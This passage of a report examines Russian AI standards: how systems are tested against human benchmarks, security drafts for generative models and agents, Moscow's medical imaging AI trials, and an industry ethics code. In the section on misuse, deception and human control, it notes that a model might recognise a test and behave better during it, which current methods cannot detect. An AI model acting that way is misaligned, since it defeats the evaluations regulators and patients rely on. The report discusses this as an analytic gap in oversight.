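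| Human benchmark | Human errors per 100 patients | AI errors per 100 patients | Verdict on the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average doctor | 25 | 15 | Passes, with 10 fewer errors |
| Elite clinic | 3 | 15 | Fails, with 12 more errors |

More data would not settle it. Even with only 100 representative test patients, the margin of error around 85% is about seven percentage points either way, so the system would still do better than the average doctor and worse than the elite clinic. The phrase "qualified operator" doesn't help either, because the average doctor and the clinic's doctors are all qualified.

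The sensible benchmark is probably whoever would otherwise do the work where the system will run. A district hospital with no cancer specialist could then accept a system that an elite clinic should reject. But this makes the human's skill one of the operating conditions, so a certificate based on a comparison with one hospital's doctors would not carry over to another hospital. A single percentage also combines missed cancers with false alarms, which have very different consequences.

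Krylov complained that most of the drafts contained no method for this comparison. The omission is awkward because the founders had put the comparison at the centre of their plan in 2019.

### Standards written for older models

Krylov also thought many of the drafts were already out of date. He said they assumed throughout that AI meant a model trained in isolation on labelled examples (supervised learning). By then, some developers were adapting models already trained on vast amounts of human material to new tasks (transfer learning), and others were using reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Krylov said neither technique fitted the drafts.

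Later standards address part of this. The ISO standard on which Rosstandart based its terminology standard describes both reinforcement and transfer learning. PNST 838-2023, which is identical to ISO/IEC 23053, provides a framework for describing machine-learning systems. The life-cycle standard, GOST R 71539-2024, covers heuristic systems as well as machine learning. These standards give developers the missing vocabulary and processes, but no test for a model that someone else trained on most of the internet, which was the harder part of Krylov's point.

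The age of the early standards is also becoming a problem. Laurent Akopyan, head of the AI company iPavlov, told Shpunt that AI standards would need revision at least every three to five years. The classification standard has been in force for longer than that, and its latest edition in the catalogue is dated January 2021.

*ПНСТ 842-2023* (2023) adapts ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model that sets out the characteristics by which to judge an AI system. The ISO original includes "intervenability", an operator's ability to step in before harm occurs. The Russian version's trial period ends on 1 January 2027, and it is unclear whether Rosstandart will turn it into a full standard.

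### Data, real and synthetic

The data used to test AI systems need standards too. TC 164 has a general series on data quality, GOST R 71484, and education has had specific rules since 1 March 2022. *ГОСТ Р 59900-2021* (2021) sets typical requirements for the data samples used to test educational AI, and *ГОСТ Р 59897-2021* (2021) covers how organisations collect, store, process, transmit and protect such data. Both probably belong to TC 164, which had a working group on education at the time.

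The newest addition concerns synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones without describing actual people. In August, Александр Теляшев (2026) reported in *В России создали национальный стандарт для синтетических данных* on a preliminary standard that combines methods of generating data with neural networks, techniques for managing privacy, and measures of quality. The Big Data Association, whose members include Yandex, Sber and VK, had worked on it with a national centre for digital cryptography since early 2025. It is unclear which technical committee is responsible.

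The association's representative said that legally available synthetic copies would open up data that was previously too sensitive for companies to use. That depends on whether the privacy measures work. A generator that fits its source too closely can reproduce real patients' records, while one that blurs them heavily may lose the rare cases that are most important for training a medical model. The three-year trial should show whether the standard's measures catch both problems. Теляшев's report also said that the full GOST that may follow would be compulsory nationwide, but that would be true only if a separate legal act made it so.

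### Information security and generative models

TC 164's founders planned standards on resistance to adversarial attacks and on AI in "protected" form, but gave no dates for either. The main security draft has since come from another committee, TC 362, which works under the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC). Падарян, Соснина and Турдаков (2026) presented the draft on 13 May in *Разработка безопасного ПО, реализующего технологии ИИ*. Their employer, the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, wrote the draft.

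This draft matters most for present-day AI because it explicitly covers generative as well as predictive models. It also reaches the software around them:

- guardrails, the mechanisms that limit a model's behaviour
- connections to databases and search engines
- calls to outside tools
- AI agents, including systems of several agents

The draft extends GOST R 56939-2024, the general standard on secure software development. Developers would have to set security requirements for the model separately from those for the rest of the program, analyse likely threats, try to break in as an attacker would, and monitor the system in use. The draft also adds two processes. The first would require developers to protect datasets, check them for dangerous content and have more than one person label the same items. The second would require training to take place in a protected environment with trusted software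 frameworks.

The institute argued that requirements should match what existing tools can check, since people were already ignoring AI rules that lacked clear criteria. The principle is fair, but the institute's own tools were still limited. By May 2026 its testing platform could handle images, tables, time series and video. Support for text classification was still planned for that quarter, and text generation was not among the planned data types.

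The institute has separate tests for language models. The best documented is SLAVA, a benchmark of about 14,000 questions on history, social studies, political science and geography, sorted by how provocative they are. Its developers drew on official sources close to the Russian state's position, so a high score partly measures agreement with that position. It is little evidence of whether a model would help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

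The draft had been trialled at the organisation that developed it, and the presenters hoped for adoption in 2026, a plan they called optimistic. It is unclear whether Rosstandart has approved it. TC 164's general standards on impact assessment and transparency can also apply to generative models but are not specific to them, and no TC 164 standard for large language models is known.

### Misuse, deception and human control

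The committee mostly considers dangers that come from malfunction. Ignatev's slides list four kinds of threat that arise when a system does not work correctly: injury and environmental damage, breaches of information security, violations of ethical norms, and uncertainty about what the product can do. A tester can look for all four by comparing what the system did with what it should have done.

Misuse doesn't fit that scheme, because a model that writes malicious code on request is working correctly from the user's point of view. Committee 362's draft comes closer to addressing misuse, with guardrails and tools for controlling a language model's output, but it mainly covers attacks on the AI system, such as data theft or the poisoning of training sets. The presentation mentioned no test for dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking.

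Deception is a deeper problem for the method. Unlike a thermometer, a capable model may recognise a test and behave better during it, in which case even a perfectly representative dataset gives the wrong result. The founders' predictability condition, under which requirements must hold in all operating conditions, would forbid this in principle. But neither the comparison with a human nor the metrological model includes a way to detect it.

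The 2019 list included loss of control without explaining it. Ignatev later described people handing more and more functions to highly autonomous machines until they lose control of complex social and technical processes, and proposed a resolution calling for human control of AI systems. SC 42 was developing practical guidance on human oversight in ISO/IEC 42105. In March 2024 the project was at an early stage, with publication planned for April 2026 and a deadline of August 2026. It is unclear whether TC 164 plans a Russian version.

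## Where the standards are used and what gives them force

Medicine is where Russian organisations have gone furthest in testing AI the way TC 164's founders intended. Most of the work comes from the Moscow health department's Centre for Diagnostics and Telemedicine, which hosts the committee's health subcommittee. Since 2020 the Centre has run an experiment in which commercial AI services analyse X-rays, CT scans and mammograms from the city's clinics.

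### The Moscow computer vision experiment

The city government authorised the experiment by a resolution of 21 November 2019, and the health department began taking applications from developers early in 2020, according to *PhthisisBioMed Artificial Medical Intelligence*. The experiment uses a radiology network that connects about 2,000 imaging machines. The network sends each scan to an AI service, which colours suspicious areas and drafts a report. A radiologist then reads the scan alongside the AI's results and writes the final report.

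*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (2025) reports that 52 AI models had processed 13,925,132 scans by 2025. A HealthManagement article (2026), which reads much like promotion, puts the total at nearly 18 million scans and the number of available services at more than 60. Both totals count all scans processed, including any the AI misread.

The entry test was simple at first. *A 178-clinical-center experiment of integrating AI solutions for lung pathology diagnosis* describes a 2020 trial on chest X-rays from 178 clinics, in which developers had to handle a live stream of images for a month. The Centre supplied two sets of 100 X-rays to check minimum performance and withheld the diagnoses. It gave developers no labelled training images, to prevent them from tuning their software to particular hospitals.

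By 2023 this had grown into a cycle of seven stages. Vasiliev and Vlazimirsky's *Methodology for testing and monitoring artificial intelligence-based software for medical diagnostics* lists them as self-testing, functional testing, calibration, technical monitoring, clinical monitoring, feedback, and refinement. The best-documented case is a mammography service from the company Third Opinion, which Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues followed for more than two years and describe in *Implementation of an artificial intelligence-based system for mammography* (2026).

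| Stage | What the testers checked | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Functional test | Basic functions, on mammograms from four women | No critical faults |
| Calibration test | Accuracy on 100 women, half of them with breast cancer | Accuracy and AUC above 0.80, and results within 10% of the developer's claims |
| Technical monitoring | Complete or partial failures on every incoming mammogram | Under 10% |
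| Clinical monitoring | An expert's rating of 80 random cases a month | Above 80% for use under public health insurance |

AUC is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen cancer case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For the clinical rating, the expert scored how well the service located its findings and how well it interpreted them, and the testers averaged the two scores.

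The service failed calibration twice, with accuracies of 0.77 and 0.74, and passed on the third attempt with 0.81. On 100 cases that difference could be luck, since the 95% confidence interval for the third result (0.73 to 0.89) includes both failing scores. In the third test, the service correctly cleared 78% of healthy women, more than 10% below the 88% that the developer claimed. Vasilev and colleagues still counted it as a pass, perhaps because they applied the limit only to accuracy and AUC.

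After several updates, the service reached an accuracy of 0.90 and an AUC of 0.92 in its seventh test. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The study describes only one calibration set, and the testers reported errors to the developer at every stage. If they used the same 100 women each time, the developer could have improved the service on those cases more than on new ones. Repeating the test after major updates was still worthwhile, because accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.81 between the fifth and sixth tests.

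This service's clinical rating started at 54.38%, ended at 80.36% and averaged about 72%. AI reading of mammograms entered Moscow's public insurance programme in June 2023, only six months after testing began. If this service was included from the start, it is unclear how it had already met the 80% requirement.

Over nine months of insured use, the AI and the radiologists disagreed critically on 0.08% of 547,909 mammograms, or roughly 440. An expert who reviewed the disputed cases agreed with the AI 32% of the time on average and with the radiologist 50%. The 0.08% measures disagreement, not error, because it excludes cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed. Only biopsies and later follow-up could reveal those.

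The Centre can also send a service back for further work or remove it. Moscow's deputy mayor, Anastasia Rakova, said that the city had carried out more than 200 tests and 500 monitoring checks in 2023, and that services needed further work in 15% of cases (bizon.ru, 2023). Some services have left altogether. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* excluded products whose participation had ended or been suspended by the organisers, as well as those that had failed verification. It is unclear how many there were.

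### Sorting X-rays without a radiologist

Since May 2024 Moscow has let AI handle some chest X-rays alone. According to HealthManagement, the software sorts them into "normal" and "abnormal". A radiologist reads the abnormal ones, and normal results go straight into the patient's record.

*The Feasibility of Double Automated Reading of Chest Radiographic Screening Results* (Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) reported clinically significant misses in 0.05% of 575,549 screening images that three AI products sorted between May and September 2024. That rate is low partly because the total includes images that went to a radiologist anyway. The software labelled 315,491 images normal, and about 290 of those showed a significant abnormality. A patient with a "normal" result therefore had about a one in 1,100 chance of a significant miss, nearly twice the overall rate.

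The team then tested whether a second AI product would catch the first one's mistakes. One product found a little over a third of the abnormalities that the other two had missed. In the reverse test, another product caught none of the 53 abnormalities that the first had missed. Adding a second product is only useful if it makes different mistakes, and certifying each product separately would not show whether it does.

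### From the experiment to national standards

Rosstandart approved the first medical AI standards on 6 December 2021, and RUSSOFT said they were based on the experiment's results. Anton Vladzimirsky, the Centre's deputy director for research, said in the interview *Компьютерное зрение в медицине и вопросы права* (2024) that 11 full standards and three preliminary ones were in force by March 2024. HealthManagement reported that the Centre has now developed 28 standards, six of which took effect in early 2026. The Centre also plans national standards for generative AI in medicine, which would begin to fill the gap in TC 164's work on such models.

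*ГОСТ Р 71737-2024* (2024), on risk management, includes tests for technical defects and a comparison of the system's output with a doctor's opinion, both of which the Centre uses in monitoring. It adds an analysis of the manufacturer's reliability and a check that the system suits the hospital's conditions of use. *ГОСТ Р 71738-2024* (2024) sets out how to test whether radiology software works on varied data, including images with artefacts. *ГОСТ Р 59921.7-2022* (2022) gives general requirements for testing image analysis and cites TC 164's basic standard on trust.

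It is less clear whether the pass marks went into the standards too. Vasilev and colleagues described theirs as specific to their study and health system. Vladzimirsky said the standards regulate how testers run technical and clinical trials, but he still wanted binding rules on the data, sample sizes, methods and metrics. He also wanted rules for checking software after registration and after each update. Zinchenko and Arzamasov had already proposed a method for the checks after registration in *Methodology for Conducting Post-Marketing Surveillance of Software as a Medical Device* (2022), which developers could use to plan their own monitoring.

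The Centre has a great deal of influence over medical AI because it drafts standards, hosts the subcommittee responsible for them, runs the experiment, and conducts the trials that developers need to register their products. This gives its drafters practical experience that most standards writers lack, but the same institution judges both the products and the methods for judging them. Independent replication would help, but the mammography study did not test the system on data from other regions or countries, and four of its twelve authors worked for the developer. According to the paper's disclosure, those four supplied information about the system but took no part in the analysis.

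### Farming, transport, education and toys

There is much less evidence of use outside medicine. In agriculture, Cognitive Pilot, a developer of driverless vehicles, and HSE wrote the sector's first national AI standard, which Rosstandart approved. Yury Minkin of Cognitive Pilot told Шпунт that such standards make AI products safer and more trustworthy to customers. He did not name a farm or manufacturer that had tested a machine against the agricultural standard.

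In transport, GOST R 59391-2021 covers driver monitoring, but it is unclear whether carriers or vehicle makers use it. It is also unclear whether the education standards on test data are used. The long-term standardisation programme has a section on industry, but there is no documented case of a factory testing its AI against the resulting standards.

The standard that affects consumers most directly took effect on 1 September 2026. It covers AI toys for children aged one to 14, including talking dolls, robots and game consoles, according to the legal news agency RAPSI's *В России появился первый ГОСТ для игрушек с искусственным интеллектом* (2026). Manufacturers previously had such toys assessed like any other electronic toy, mainly for physical safety. The new standard adds requirements for:

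- data protection, including minimal collection, parental consent and special rules for biometrics
- control over connections to outside services
- the content of conversations, with a ban on scenarios that could cause fear, anxiety, aggression or excessive attachment

The last item is a rare case of a Russian standard addressing how a conversational AI might harm its user psychologically. It is also the hardest item to test, because a child's excessive attachment to a doll may take months to develop, while a laboratory can test whether the doll catches fire in an afternoon. The standard doesn't cover general-purpose software or digital services, so it doesn't protect a child who talks to an ordinary chatbot on a phone.

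iXBT's *В России вводят первый ГОСТ для ИИ-игрушек* (2026) told readers that manufacturers would have to take the new requirements into account. As with any GOST R, that is true only if a law or contract requires it. Neither RAPSI nor iXBT named the committee that prepared the standard, so it cannot be credited to TC 164 on this evidence.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Medical registration gives the standards the most force. Nobody can sell medical AI for routine use in Russia without it, and the regulator puts all such software in class 3, the highest risk class. *Правовое регулирование вопросов, связанных с применением технологий искусственного интеллекта* (2024), a legal compendium from a Health Ministry institute, describes the process. For technical trials, a developer submits its own test reports, access to the software, and documents on its life cycle. Expert reviewers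 can then reject the product if the developer has not proved that it is safe, if the data do not confirm its quality or effectiveness, or if the risk of harm outweighs the benefit. Third Opinion's mammography service went through this process and holds registration certificate 2022/16534.

None of this makes a TC 164 standard compulsory by name. But reviewers can reject a device that doesn't meet the normative documents listed in its file, so a developer that lists a GOST R there would probably have to comply with it. Developers also have a practical reason to follow the medical standards, because the Centre that drafted them runs some of the trials.

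Developers also face financial pressure. Under a Moscow resolution of December 2023, a developer's grant depends on how many scans its service has analysed and on a fixed price for each type of scan. The health department sets the requirements for taking part, and a developer whose service is suspended loses income. The federal insurance programme for 2024 also allows for the cost of AI in mammography, but only for registered products, and clinics can't charge more for an AI-assisted reading than for one by two radiologists. Both schemes require developers to satisfy the health authorities, but it is unclear whether either cites a GOST R.

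Experimental legal regimes mostly relax rules. A federal law of April 2020 created one for AI in Moscow, to run for five years from 1 July 2020. During the pandemic, the Health Ministry required AI systems for COVID-19 to be registered as medical products, but it allowed unregistered ones under the Moscow law. In return, the city could set its own technical requirements. A regime like this could require participants to meet a standard before they join, but no case is documented.

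The remaining routes have even less behind them:

| Route | What exists | Documented case involving a TC 164 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Citation in law | The general exceptions for defence, state secrets and nuclear safety | None |
| Procurement | Health Ministry guidance from February 2024 on buying medical AI | None |
| Certification | A planned national system; Yandex's certificate under the original ISO/IEC 42001 | None |

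Krylov instead expected informal pressure to lead people to follow the standards. He told Shpunt that funders and the people who decide whether to adopt AI systems would come to demand compliance. He doubted that patients and doctors would trust a system more because someone had signed a certificate.

### The committee in national policy

National policy could change the committee's position most through certification. The national AI strategy, which President Putin approved in 2019 and amended in February 2024, calls for a certification system that would generally be voluntary for companies but compulsory for operators of critical information infrastructure. Under Russian law, these include hospitals, banks and transport operators. The strategy also calls for compulsory use of "trusted" AI wherever a failure could damage national security.

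TC 164 is the obvious candidate to decide what certifiers would test. At a congress in September 2024, experts discussed conformity assessment as a way to increase trust in AI and linked the subject to the committee, according to gostinfo.ru (2024). They produced recommendations, but the account mentions no certificate or accredited laboratory. Anyone setting up a certification system would also have to choose between the strategy's definition of trusted AI and the one in GOST R 59276.

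The strategy also sets a target of raising the share of citizens who trust AI from 55% in 2022 to 80% in 2030. TC 164's standards could help if they made systems better and people noticed, but advertising or habit can also raise trust without any improvement in quality.

One of the strategy's principles seems to conflict with current practice in Moscow. It rules out leaving responsible moral choices to AI, including any decision that could affect a person's life or health. Software that clears a chest X-ray without a radiologist makes such a decision whenever it misses a tumour. The city might answer that a person or company remains legally responsible, which the strategy also requires, or that sorting images is not a moral choice. The compendium's summary of the strategy doesn't explain how to distinguish moral choices from other decisions.

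The government's 2020 framework for regulating AI and robotics listed a national system of standardisation and conformity assessment among its three tasks, and the federal AI project then set the numerical target for standards. The newest body is a commission on AI development under Maxim Oreshkin of the presidential administration and Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko. It held its second meeting on 15 July 2026, according to the Kremlin's notice *Заседание Комиссии по вопросам развития технологий искусственного интеллекта* (2026). The ministers of industry, finance and digital development attended, as did the heads of Sberbank and the online retailer Wildberries. It is unclear whether TC 164 has any formal role in the commission's work.

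### The AI Alliance's Code of Ethics

Russia's AI companies have a separate voluntary code, the Code of Ethics in the field of AI, which covers civilian systems. The AI Alliance, an industry association, runs the secretariat of the commission that implements it. Organisations join by application, appear in a public register and appoint an ethics officer.

| | TC 164's standards | Code of Ethics |
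|---|---|---|
| Approval or oversight | Rosstandart approves them | A commission with a secretariat at the AI Alliance |
| Content | Terms, processes, requirements and test methods | Principles of conduct |
| How an organisation takes part | It applies a particular standard | It joins the Code as a whole |
| "Strong" AI | Outside the basic standard on trust | Signatories should help identify and prevent threats from it |

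The last row matters most for AI safety. The Code has a clause on controlling recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself. Under the clause, signatories should cooperate in checking information about ways to create "strong" AI, and the state should control the use of such technology. TC 164's general standards on trust and testing have no equivalent. But the clause gives developers no threshold, test or procedure, so a company could sign the Code without changing its practices.

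The Code and TC 164's standards could complement each other. The Code recommends that signatories develop risk assessment methods and allows them to set up voluntary certification, and both tasks need the kind of test methods that TC 164 writes. The Code applies to ethical questions that neither legislation nor "acts of technical regulation" have settled, though it is debatable whether that phrase includes a voluntary GOST R.

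The documented connection between the standards and the Code is slight. In November 2023 Rosstandart approved a preliminary standard that surveys ethical and social concerns about AI. HSE prepared it from an ISO report, and TC 164 submitted it. The Health Ministry institute's compendium, in its pages on this standard, lists the signing of the Code and Sber's five principles for AI as examples of practice in Eurasia. It is unclear whether those examples come from the standard or from the compilers. The standard explicitly does not promote any particular set of values, so even a mention of the Code would not be an endorsement.
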